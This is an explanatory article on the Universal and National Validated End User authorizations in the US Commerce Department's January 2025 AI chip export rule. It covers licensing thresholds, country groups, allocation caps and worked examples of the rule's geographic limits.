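# The Universal and National Validated End User Authorizations in the January 2025 US AI Chip Export Rule

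## How chip export licences and pre-approved data centers worked before January 2025

The Universal and National Validated End User authorizations are two kinds of advance approval in US export control law for companies that want large numbers of advanced AI chips in data centers outside the United States. Both come from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule of 15 January 2025 better known as the Diffusion rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods.

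A validated end user (VEU) is a company that the US government has approved in advance to receive specified controlled goods, so its suppliers do not need a separate licence for each shipment. The Universal authorization (UVEU) let a company from the United States or 18 listed partners build data centers in most of the world. The National authorization (NVEU) covered one country at a time, up to a cap on computing power. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, but the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

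BIS based the two tiers on existing rules. It had required export licences for AI chips since October 2022 and had run a programme for trusted customers since 2007, which it opened to data centers in October 2024.

### Exports, reexports, transfers and licences

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover three kinds of movement:

- an export, which sends an item out of the United States;
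- a reexport, which sends an item from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, which changes the end user or end use of an item inside one foreign country, as when a cloud company in Riyadh sells its servers to another firm in the city.

Whether a movement needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the parties and the intended use. BIS gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the entry for that number sets out which destinations require a licence. A licence permits a particular transaction between named parties. BIS publishes its review policy in advance, so applicants know whether to expect a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. A licence exception, by contrast, is a standing permission in the regulations, open to anyone who meets its conditions.

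Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. US export regulations apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan and sent to Saudi Arabia can therefore need a US export licence.

### Which chips the controls cover

The class that matters for the two tiers is ECCN 3A090.a. BIS set its present limits in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls into the class if it has either:

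- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

TPP measures computing power. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each such computation as two operations. The operations figure on a datasheet therefore normally includes the doubling, and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

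Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,825, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the H100 performs about twice as many operations, so the product is the same. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but the definition uses the ordinary "dense" rate. The limits in the 2025 rule are in the hundreds of millions or billions of TPP, so it is convenient to express them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the TPP of one H100.

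Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches a density of 5.92 if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. At a TPP of 4,000, the limit is about 676 square millimetres. The H100's die is roughly 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19, although its TPP alone would put it in the class.

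BIS added a second measure, density, because of how the industry responded to the first controls. The 2022 controls combined processing performance with interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. According to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the interconnect limit, and BIS judged that these could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. BIS dropped the interconnect test in 2023. CSET suggests that BIS probably also wanted to catch weaker chips that a buyer could use in greater numbers. A performance threshold of 1,600 alone would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data center products, whereas density separates newer, more efficient designs from old ones.

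The controls also depend on intended use. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers is outside ECCN 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, and above that figure it can qualify for a licence exception. Putting several weaker chips on one circuit board does not avoid the control, because the calculation applies to the whole board. Entry 4A090.a covers computers and assemblies that contain 3A090.a chips, and entries ending in ".z" cover equipment classified elsewhere on the control list that meets the same limits. BIS kept the 3A090.a thresholds when it reissued the entry a month after the Diffusion rule, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

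### From China to three country groups

The first controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for advanced chips bound for China. The agency cited China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology feeds military modernization. By the next revision, the requirement also covered Macau.

In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to three country groups in its regulations. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 covers countries of missile technology concern, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS left out countries that were also in Group A:5 or A:6, which contain countries friendly to the United States. This excluded Israel, which is in D:4 and A:6, and Cyprus, which is in D:5 and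 A:6. By CSET's count, the extension added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

BIS could still approve exports that required a licence. It reviewed applications for Macau and Group D:5 countries with a presumption of denial. For the other newly covered countries it applied a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. In CSET's examples, a licence to send an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud would probably be approved, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba would probably be denied. CSET described this as the first time BIS had used a buyer's headquarters to deal with evasion. The location of a company's headquarters later determined which of the two tiers it could apply for.

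An H100 exported to a country outside the three groups, such as Germany or Malaysia, needed no licence unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country was a party to the deal. The Diffusion rule later extended the licence requirement worldwide. The earlier rules also left a gap for remote access. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the chips for data centers abroad, but CSET noted that they could still rent time on them from cloud providers, including American ones.

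### The validated end user programme before data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the validated end-user (VEU) programme on 19 June 2007, according to its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). By 2024 the programme covered facilities in two countries, China and India. An approved company could receive listed items at listed addresses under one general authorization. Companies in China could use the items only for civil purposes, while those in India could also use them for military purposes.

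Most of the companies on the list were in the semiconductor industry. They included the Chinese operations of Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make chip-manufacturing equipment, as well as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi. The two factories had unusually broad approvals, which covered nearly everything they needed to make memory chips except extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment.

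BIS removed Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former Dalian plant from the validated end user list, effective 31 December 2025. It estimated that the three removals would lead to 1,000 additional licence applications a year, which gives some idea of how useful the status was. The removals also show that BIS can revoke the status even when a company has built a factory that relies on it.

### What the October 2024 rule added

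On 30 September 2024 BIS announced that it would open the programme to data centers. It published the rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 2 October, and the rule took effect the same day. The existing programme became the "General VEU", and the new one was called the "Data Center VEU".

In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that if a data center met strict security requirements once, at the start, its American suppliers could ship to it under a general authorization instead of many individual licences. Most buyers in the newly covered countries outside Group D:5 already had a presumption of approval for licences, so they gained mainly speed and certainty.

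The new category was open to data centers in any destination where 3A090 chips needed a licence, except those in Group D:5. Unlike the 2025 rule, it did not exclude Macau by name. It covered all controlled items necessary for a data center, except "600 series" military items and items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons. Holders could use the chips only at their own approved facilities. They could move chips between those facilities within the same country, but needed specific permission for any reexport.

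Each approval also covered only one country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. An American cloud provider that wanted to build in Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan would have needed approval for each. The January 2025 rule kept this limit for the National authorization but dropped it for the Universal authorization.

An applicant had to give BIS the information required of any VEU candidate, including its ownership, its addresses and the items it wanted. For a data center it also had to supply:

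- the reasons it needed the controlled items;
- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it;
- an account of its ties to governments, militaries and organizations on US restricted-party lists;
- a description of physical and logical security at each site, and of the rules for employees' access;
- an information security plan, which had to cover incident response, personnel security and the amount of computing power each end use required;
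- an explanation of its network architecture and service providers;
- a supply chain plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the data center;
- an overview of its export control training and compliance procedures.

These requirements called for descriptions and plans but set few measurable standards. BIS's explanatory preamble mentioned compliance with relevant National Institute of Standards and Technology standards, but the regulation required only a "cybersecurity plan". It also did not cap the number of chips. BIS intended to set each company's conditions in its approval letter, according to the risk. These could include barring access by people working for organizations of concern and limiting the computing power that such organizations could obtain. This let the government treat a hospital network and a giant AI cluster differently, but applicants could not know beforehand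 what would be enough.

The host government's role was also loosely defined. According to the preamble, an interested company's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give assurances about the safe use of the technology. The press announcement said only that the programme "may include" government assurances. The regulation did not list them among the factors for decision, although it directed officials to consider the country's export controls and its adherence to multilateral control regimes.

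Once approved, a data center had to report to BIS twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January. Each report had to cover, as appropriate, the center's chip inventory, the dates it received the chips, the current use of its computing power and its customers. The center also had to admit US officials for on-site reviews. A company that was denied approval faced no formal penalty and could still apply for ordinary licences.

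### How the End-User Review Committee decides

The End-User Review Committee rules on every validated end user (VEU) application. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, as appropriate, other agencies. Its procedures, set out in *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* (reproduced on the regulations website CustomsMobile), date from June 2007 and were still in the regulations in August 2026.

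The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company, or to approve additional items for one already on the list, but it can remove a company by majority vote. A single department can therefore block an approval, but any member agency that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, the interagency body that also hears disputes over licences.

The committee has 30 calendar days to decide after its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. A data center case could easily have taken much longer than a month, since it involved collecting security plans, customer lists and possibly a foreign government's assurances. The government may also nominate a company, which is free to decline.

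### Whether any data center won approval

There is no sign that any company obtained Data Center VEU status before January 2025. BIS had expected only ten applications. The list of validated end users published with the October 2024 rule contained only General VEUs, but that was the programme's first day. The Diffusion rule is stronger evidence, because in it BIS recounted the history of the Data Center VEU without naming any company that had obtained it. Under the 2024 announcement, an approved data center could begin to receive chips only after BIS had put its name and location in the regulations, so any approval in use would have been public. BIS does not publish pending or refused applications, and the number of applicants is unknown.

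The Data Center VEU programme had only fifteen weeks to produce results before BIS published the Diffusion rule, which split the programme into the Universal and National authorizations.

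## Country groups and the routes to chips under the January 2025 rule

From 15 May 2025, the Diffusion rule would have required a licence to export, reexport or transfer an AI chip in ECCN 3A090.a, or a computer containing one, anywhere in the world. The rule also provided several ways to avoid needing a licence or to improve the chances of getting one. These depended on where the buyer and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters, where the data center was and how much computing power the buyer wanted.

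The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced this scheme and formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### A licence requirement for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the worldwide requirement as an extension of its earlier controls, which aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from military and intelligence services in China and other countries of concern. By 2025 it was also worried about large clusters of chips elsewhere, because developers need such clusters to train the most advanced AI models.

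BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. If only exports to some countries need a licence, such a buyer can move its purchases to a country where no licence is needed. With a worldwide requirement, the government would also learn where the chips were, who was using them and for what purpose.

BIS made a matching change to the foreign direct product rule, so that a chip made in Taiwan came under US export regulations wherever it was going. BIS kept this change when it rescinded the Diffusion rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

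Some chips stayed outside the worldwide requirement. Less powerful chips, in ECCN 3A090.b, still needed a licence only for export to the countries covered by the October 2023 rules. BIS also extended an existing licence exception to most of the world for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips.

### When companies had to comply

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Chips already in transit on that date could be delivered under the old rules until 16 June.

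A later deadline, 15 January 2026, applied to three paragraphs of the Guidelines (Supplement No. 10 to Part 748), which set the conditions for both the Universal and the National authorization. Paragraph 14 covers the baseline security of chips and data, paragraph 15 cybersecurity for AI systems, and paragraph 18 the vetting of staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that companies could use the new licence exceptions or apply for an authorization immediately, without waiting for either deadline.

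### Listed, embargoed and other destinations

BIS divided the world into three groups. The listed destinations were the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for choosing them:

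- the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies;
- the destination had an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies and partners.

When BIS applied the same list to AI models, it worded the second criterion differently, referring to uses with significant economic benefits. It did not explain how each destination met the criteria or why other destinations did not.

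The embargoed destinations were Macau and the countries in Group D:5, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for exports to these places and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. Read literally, the Diffusion rule also treated Cyprus as embargoed, because the 2025 review policy did not repeat the exemption that had covered Cyprus since 2023.

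The other destinations were all the remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Their position changed most. Before the rule, buyers in Poland and Israel generally needed no licence. Saudi buyers needed one, but with a presumption of approval and no fixed limit on quantity. Under the new rule, all of them faced a licence requirement and a national cap.

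### Controlled model weights

BIS applied the worldwide licence requirement to some AI models as well as to chips. It created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The operation count includes later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

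A country that cannot buy enough chips to train an advanced model could still obtain a finished one by stealing its weights. BIS argued that a single theft could do lasting damage, because a thief can send copies anywhere in the world instantly. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to develop weapons.

BIS used the number of operations used to train a model as a rough measure of its abilities, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world, and foreign developers also offered such models.

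The definition had two main exclusions. BIS left out published, or "open-weight", models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also left out any unpublished model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The threshold could therefore rise. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, unpublished models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence.

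Companies could fine-tune a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 additional operations, or 25 percent of the benchmark-based figure if that was higher, without bringing it under the control.

Applications to send controlled weights to users based outside the listed destinations faced a presumption of denial. Users based in listed destinations could receive the weights without a licence, even at a facility elsewhere, if the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the Guidelines. Developers could still offer access to a model over the internet, because the rule added no restriction on services that leave the weights with the developer. BIS removed the whole entry in November 2026.

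### Small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million each calendar year without a licence. That equals about 1,700 H100s, which matches the White House estimate reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS set the limit well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations.

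The limit applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips and covered its purchases from all suppliers, so a company could not obtain more by ordering through several subsidiaries or vendors. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the supplier had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the export. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before any shipment above about 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country.

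The drafting left some doubt about where companies could use the LPP exception. The section on small orders, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excludes only embargoed destinations and buyers based there. But a general restriction in the same rule lists the exceptions that companies may use for these chips in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and LPP is not on the list. Applied strictly, this restriction would have prevented companies from using LPP for Saudi Arabia, which is in Group D:4. BIS's explanation gives no sign that the agency intended this.

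### Buyers based in listed destinations

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) had no quantity limit. It was open to buyers located in a listed destination if their headquarters and any ultimate parent were also in listed destinations. Despite its name, it was separate from the two data center authorizations.

The buyer had to sign a certificate once. It agreed that without permission from BIS it would not:

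- pass the chips to a company based or located outside the listed destinations;
- rent computing power to such a company for training a model with controlled weights;
- supply the chips for any use or user that US export rules prohibit, such as a weapons programme.

The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster concluded that there were "effectively no export restrictions" to the listed destinations. That was broadly true for buyers headquartered there, but a Malaysian company's subsidiary in Germany could not use the exception.

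BIS also added an exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), to protect supply chains. It let private companies outside the embargoed group receive chips to develop, produce or store them, and these chips did not count towards country limits. It did not let companies use the chips to train AI models. Morrison Foerster reported that ACM remained in effect after the November 2026 rescission.

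### Ordinary licences and the country allocation

In the other destinations, a buyer with neither authorization needed an ordinary licence for anything more than a small order. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and under a policy of denial after that. All licensed buyers in a country shared its allocation, which was the same for India as for Malta.

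The figure capped the combined total for the three years. BIS planned to add up the computing power it licensed to each country and publish the totals on its website. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and neither did chips that later broke, went missing or left the country through resale. Because the count began on 1 January 2025, licences issued under the old rules that spring could have used up part of an allocation before companies had to comply with the new ones. Small orders under LPP did not count because BIS counted only licensed chips.

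A government could have its country's allocation increased by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by giving the United States a government-to-government assurance that it would protect the chips. BIS would then name the country in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, which was empty when the rule came out. A company could help start talks between the two governments by including contact details for suitable foreign officials in its licence application to BIS.

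Each application had to include a purchase order, which could be conditional on approval. BIS would generally license only the quantity ordered, and licences would normally last one year instead of four. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the allocations to let users in these countries develop any model short of the frontier. The limit did not ensure that they would stay short of it, because a single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for controlled weights, in about two months. BIS also wanted the limit to encourage companies to seek validated end user status, which gave access to far more chips.

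### The two authorizations

Chips for companies with a Universal or National authorization did not count against the country allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a "company ABC" that at first has no authorization, so chips licensed to it use up part of the host country's allocation. Once it obtains a National authorization, it has its own separate allocation in that country.

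The Universal authorization limited the share of its total computing power that a company could place in different parts of the world. The National authorization set a cap for each company in each country, which rose in stages to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. At that level, a company with this authorization could have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as all the licensed buyers there combined.

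### How headquarters and location worked together

BIS considered both where a company was based and where it wanted to build, but the test for where it was based varied. To use AIA, a buyer needed both its headquarters and its ultimate parent in listed destinations. The Universal authorization required only one of the two, so a Malaysian subsidiary of an American company could qualify through its parent. A company faced a presumption of denial if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent was in an embargoed destination.

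The table shows the main routes for a data center outside the United States.

| Headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent | Data center in a listed destination | Data center in one of the other destinations | Data center in an embargoed destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in listed destinations | AIA exception, with no limit on quantity | Universal or National authorization; small-order exception; ordinary licence | Licence only, with a presumption of denial |
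| Both in other destinations | National authorization; small-order exception; licence with a presumption of approval | National authorization; small-order exception; licence up to the country allocation | Licence only, with a presumption of denial |
| Either in an embargoed destination | Licence only, with a presumption of denial | Licence only, with a presumption of denial | Licence only, with a presumption of denial |

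The licensing provisions overlapped when a company based in the United States or another listed destination wanted to build in one of the other destinations. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any buyer based in a listed destination and included no cap. The next applied the country allocation to any export to one of the other destinations. BIS said in public guidance that chips licensed to such a company would count against the host country's allocation, but it did not say whether the company could still expect approval after the allocation had run out.

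As an example of the differences, three companies might each want 20,000 H100s for a data center in Malaysia. Each order would have a total TPP of 316.5 million.

**An American company** cannot use AIA, because Malaysia is not a listed destination, and the small-order exception covers only about 1,700 chips a year. Under ordinary licences, its order would use 40 percent of Malaysia's allocation. A Universal authorization would remove the need for licences, and the order would not count against the allocation. The same authorization could cover a later data center in Brazil, as long as the company stayed within the authorization's geographic limits.

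**A Malaysian company** that wants to build the same data center in Malaysia cannot obtain a Universal authorization. If both it and the American company relied on ordinary licences, their orders would leave room for only about 9,900 more H100s in Malaysia until the end of 2027, unless the Malaysian government obtained a higher allocation. A National authorization would cover the Malaysian company's whole order, which is below even the cap for early 2025. The company would need a separate National authorization to build in Indonesia as well.

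**A Chinese-owned company based in Malaysia** faces a presumption of denial from the first chip and cannot use the small-order exception. BIS's explanation excluded companies based in embargoed destinations from the National authorization, and the Guidelines separately barred Chinese control of a holder, although one sentence in the regulation, read alone, seemed to open the authorization to any company located in an eligible country. The October 2023 rules had already treated such a Chinese-owned company the same way. The 2025 rule would have made it harder to get around that restriction through an independent Malaysian buyer, because the buyer would also have needed a licence, an authorization or a certificate for a small order.

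## The Universal authorization: one approval for many countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that American AI developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad to keep their lead, and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. The Universal authorization gave a cloud company a single approval instead of a separate one for each country, and it could cover countries the company had not yet chosen when it applied. In return, the company had to keep at least three quarters of its computing power in the listed destinations.

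### Who qualified and where they could build

A company could apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in a listed destination. Once approved, it could build data centers anywhere except in the embargoed destinations. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), gave shipments under the authorization their own code, C76, in the electronic system where US exporters declare shipments. The system would accept the code for any country outside the embargoed group.

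The either-or test helped companies with mixed ownership. A cloud company with its headquarters in London and a Saudi ultimate parent could not use the AIA exception, even for a site in Germany, because AIA required both the headquarters and the ultimate parent to be in listed destinations. The company could still apply for a Universal authorization and use it in Germany and Brazil.

### Applying for the authorization

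One company may own a data center's building, another its chips, and a third may provide the guards. BIS made the owner of the chips the applicant. If a cloud company filled a rented building in Malaysia with its own chips, the cloud company, not the landlord, would apply. If another company operated the chips, that company needed a Universal authorization too.

A company applied by submitting a request for an advisory opinion that listed the items it wanted and their ECCNs. It had to certify that it would follow the Guidelines, with the later deadline for the paragraphs on security and staff vetting. If some of the conditions were outside its control, for example because its landlord employed the guards, it had to name the other companies involved and attach their signed certifications.

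Most of the supporting information was the same as in October 2024, but the January 2025 rule made the list shorter for Universal applicants. According to CustomsMobile's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization*, only National applicants had to:

- list their current and potential customers;
- explain how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

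BIS also narrowed a question about government and military ties to cover only embargoed destinations. But it left a broader question elsewhere in the list about business with any government or military organization, so an American cloud company would still have had to describe any Defense Department contracts.

#### The 30-day decision

BIS committed to deciding complete Universal applications within 30 days of receiving them, "as appropriate". A decision could take longer because the End-User Review Committee had its own 30-day period, which could start later and pause (CustomsMobile, *End-User Review Committee Procedures*).

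Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) analyzed the rule for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. They expected the process to be streamlined for the largest American cloud companies, but warned that coordination among four departments could make it slower than some applicants hoped.

#### No extra conditions at approval

BIS could not attach any requirement beyond the Guidelines when it granted the original application, so a company could read the Guidelines and know what it would have to do. In October 2024, BIS had instead planned to set each company's conditions in its approval letter. For National applicants, however, BIS could add requirements based on the risks of the location.

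The committee judged applications by the factors in BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, which the January 2025 rule left unchanged. These included the company's record on export controls, its technology roadmap and its relationships with US and foreign companies. The regulation set no minimum standard for any of them, so the committee could still refuse a company that was willing to follow every Guideline.

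BIS also kept the power to revise, suspend or revoke an authorization. A company had to promptly report any material change in its circumstances, even while its application was pending.

A Universal applicant did not need a government-to-government assurance from each host country. However, under CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, if a country had made such an arrangement with the United States and either government withdrew from it, BIS could end a Universal holder's right to operate in that country.

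#### From approval to the first shipment

BIS would add each approved company to the public list of validated end users. The company could choose whether the list showed a data center's physical address or a corporate address. A Universal holder could show suppliers its approval letter until BIS updated the list, whereas the October 2024 program required companies to wait for their listing.

Before the first shipment, a supplier had to get the company to certify how it would use the items and comply with the programme. The supplier also had to tell the company in writing which items it was sending under the authorization.

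### Notices for new sites and moved chips

A Universal holder did not have to apply again for each new data center, but it had to notify BIS by deadlines set in two separate provisions.

**The 180-day notice** applied to any data center at a new location. The company had to send BIS the physical address at least 180 days before the first chips arrived, whether they came from the United States, another country or another site in the same country. BIS wanted the address so it could update the public list that showed suppliers where they could ship. The approval letter could cover a delay in publishing the new address, but the regulation did not let the company use the letter to shorten the 180 days.

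When BIS approved a company, it would list the sites named in the original application, and it said the notice applied to data centers that came later. Companies therefore had a reason to include as many planned sites as possible in the application, since BIS aimed to decide applications in 30 days.

**The 60-day notice**, in paragraph 5 of the Guidelines, applied when a company:

- planned to move chips between countries under the authorization; or
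- planned to build a data center or install one in a country it had not included in an earlier notice.

The two notices overlapped when a company entered a new country.

| What the company planned | 180-day notice | 60-day notice |
|---|---|---|
| First data center in a new country | Yes | Yes |
| Another data center in the same country, with chips from a supplier | Yes | No |
| Moving chips between existing sites in different countries | No | Yes |
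| Moving chips between existing sites in the same country | No | No |

The 60-day notice could be due before the 180-day notice because the two periods were counted back from different events. Suppose a company planned to start building its first data center in Brazil on 1 March 2026 and to receive chips there on 1 December. It would have had to give the 60-day notice by 31 December 2025, ahead of construction, and the 180-day notice by 4 June 2026. If it had rented a finished building instead, the 180-day notice would have been due first. Neither provision referred to the other, and BIS did not state in them whether one early notice could satisfy both requirements.

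The 180-day notice provision gave BIS no express power to object, but under paragraph 5 BIS could require a licence for a transfer between countries or set additional conditions for entering a new country. The promise of no extra conditions therefore protected a company only when it first obtained the authorization. A company planning to expand into Kazakhstan could not know from the Guidelines alone what BIS would require of it there.

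The Universal authorization made chips easier to move than the October 2024 program had. A holder could send chips from its data center in Brazil to its data center in Chile after giving notice, without specific permission.

### The geographic limits

Paragraph 6 of the Guidelines limited how a Universal holder could spread its computing power around the world:

- at most 25 percent could be outside the listed destinations;
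- at most 7 percent could be in any one country outside the listed destinations;
- for a company headquartered in the United States, at most 50 percent could be outside the United States.

The percentages applied to the company's total AI computing power, which was the combined TPP of all the 3A090.a chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. The total included chips exported before 2025, but not weaker chips or chips that the company rented from an unrelated company.

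The 50 percent limit applied on the two reporting dates each year, 1 February and 1 August. An American company could therefore exceed it in March and still comply if it had added enough chips at home by 1 August. Paragraph 6 gave no dates for the other two limits. Read literally, it required a company to meet them whenever it transferred or installed chips.

Paragraph 6 also had a drafting gap. It applied the 25 and 7 percent limits to Universal holders "headquartered in" listed destinations, which did not cover a Malaysian subsidiary that qualified only through its American parent. BIS wrote in its explanation that the limits would apply to all Universal holders, so it probably did not intend to exempt such companies.

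BIS did not explain how it had arrived at the three percentages when it set them out. The research firm Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that the 50 percent limit was meant to keep the United States at the center of training for the most advanced models. The limit was imprecise for that purpose because it counted all advanced chips, including those that only ran finished models. BIS restricted the location of advanced training more directly in another paragraph of the Guidelines.

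### A worked example

Suppose two companies each own 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. One is headquartered in the United States and the other in the United Kingdom. The table shows how the limits would apply to each. The figures in this example are the author's arithmetic.

| Location of the chips | American company | British company |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 | No minimum |
| All listed destinations, including the United States | At least 750,000 | At least 750,000 |
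| All other destinations together | At most 250,000 | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of the other destinations | At most 70,000 | At most 70,000 |

The more the American company places in other destinations, the less it can place in the 18 partners. It can place up to 500,000 in the partners if it places none in other destinations, but no more than 250,000 if it places the full 250,000 in those destinations.

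To use the full 25 percent, either company must build in at least four of the other destinations. Three countries at the 7 percent limit would hold 210,000, which leaves 40,000 for a fourth.

Ken Glueck was an executive vice president at Oracle, an American software and cloud company that opposed the rule. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) did a similar calculation, dividing 25 by 7 to get 3.57, and argued that the limits effectively reduced 143 countries to "three and a half". That would be true of a company that built up to the limit in each country. But 3.57 is the minimum number of countries a company would need to use its full share, and paragraph 6 set no maximum. The company in the example could also have placed 10,000 H100-equivalents in each of 25 countries.

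#### Adding chips at the limit

Suppose the American company already has 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and wants to add 10,000. If it simply ships them, it will have 80,000 there out of a total of 1,010,000, or 7.9 percent. To stay within 7 percent, it needs a total of:

80,000 ÷ 0.07 = 1,142,857

The company must therefore own about 143,000 more H100-equivalents in total, with 10,000 in Malaysia and about 133,000 in other countries. If it was also at the 50 percent limit, at least about 71,000 of the new chips would have to be in the United States.

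The other limits were less demanding. A company at the 25 percent limit would have to add 40,000 in total for each 10,000 it added in the other destinations. An American company at the 50 percent limit would have to add 20,000 in total for each 10,000 it added abroad.

The percentages could also change even if a company shipped nothing. If the American company retired 100,000 H100-equivalents at home, its 70,000 in Malaysia would rise from 7 to 7.8 percent of the total. Paragraph 6 limited what a company could "transfer or install", so it arguably prevented further shipments to Malaysia without requiring the company to remove chips already there.

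#### Large and small companies

The Universal authorization's limit was a percentage of a company's total computing power, so large companies could place more chips in a country than small ones. The National authorization had the same fixed cap for every company. A Universal holder with 100,000 H100-equivalents could place only 7,000 of them in Malaysia, and would need to own about 286,000 in total to place 20,000 there.

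For a company with fewer than about 24,000 chips, the 7 percent limit was lower than the yearly limit of the small-order exception. Paragraph 6 did not exempt chips received under that exception, so a small cloud company that wanted to concentrate its chips in one country might have been better off without the authorization.

Because BIS measured computing power, the number of chips a company could place abroad depended on the chip model. Patel and colleagues calculated that 49,901 H100s had the same TPP as 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. At that ratio, the 70,000 H100-equivalents in the example would be about 18,500 GB300s. Newer chips in American data centers would also raise the company's total computing power, and therefore the amount it could place abroad.

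Glueck objected to this link between a company's chips at home and abroad. A company that installed more chips in the United States for gaming or business software could send more to Malaysia, although nothing had changed in Malaysia. Glueck argued that if a given number of chips in a country was dangerous, it was dangerous whatever the company did at home.

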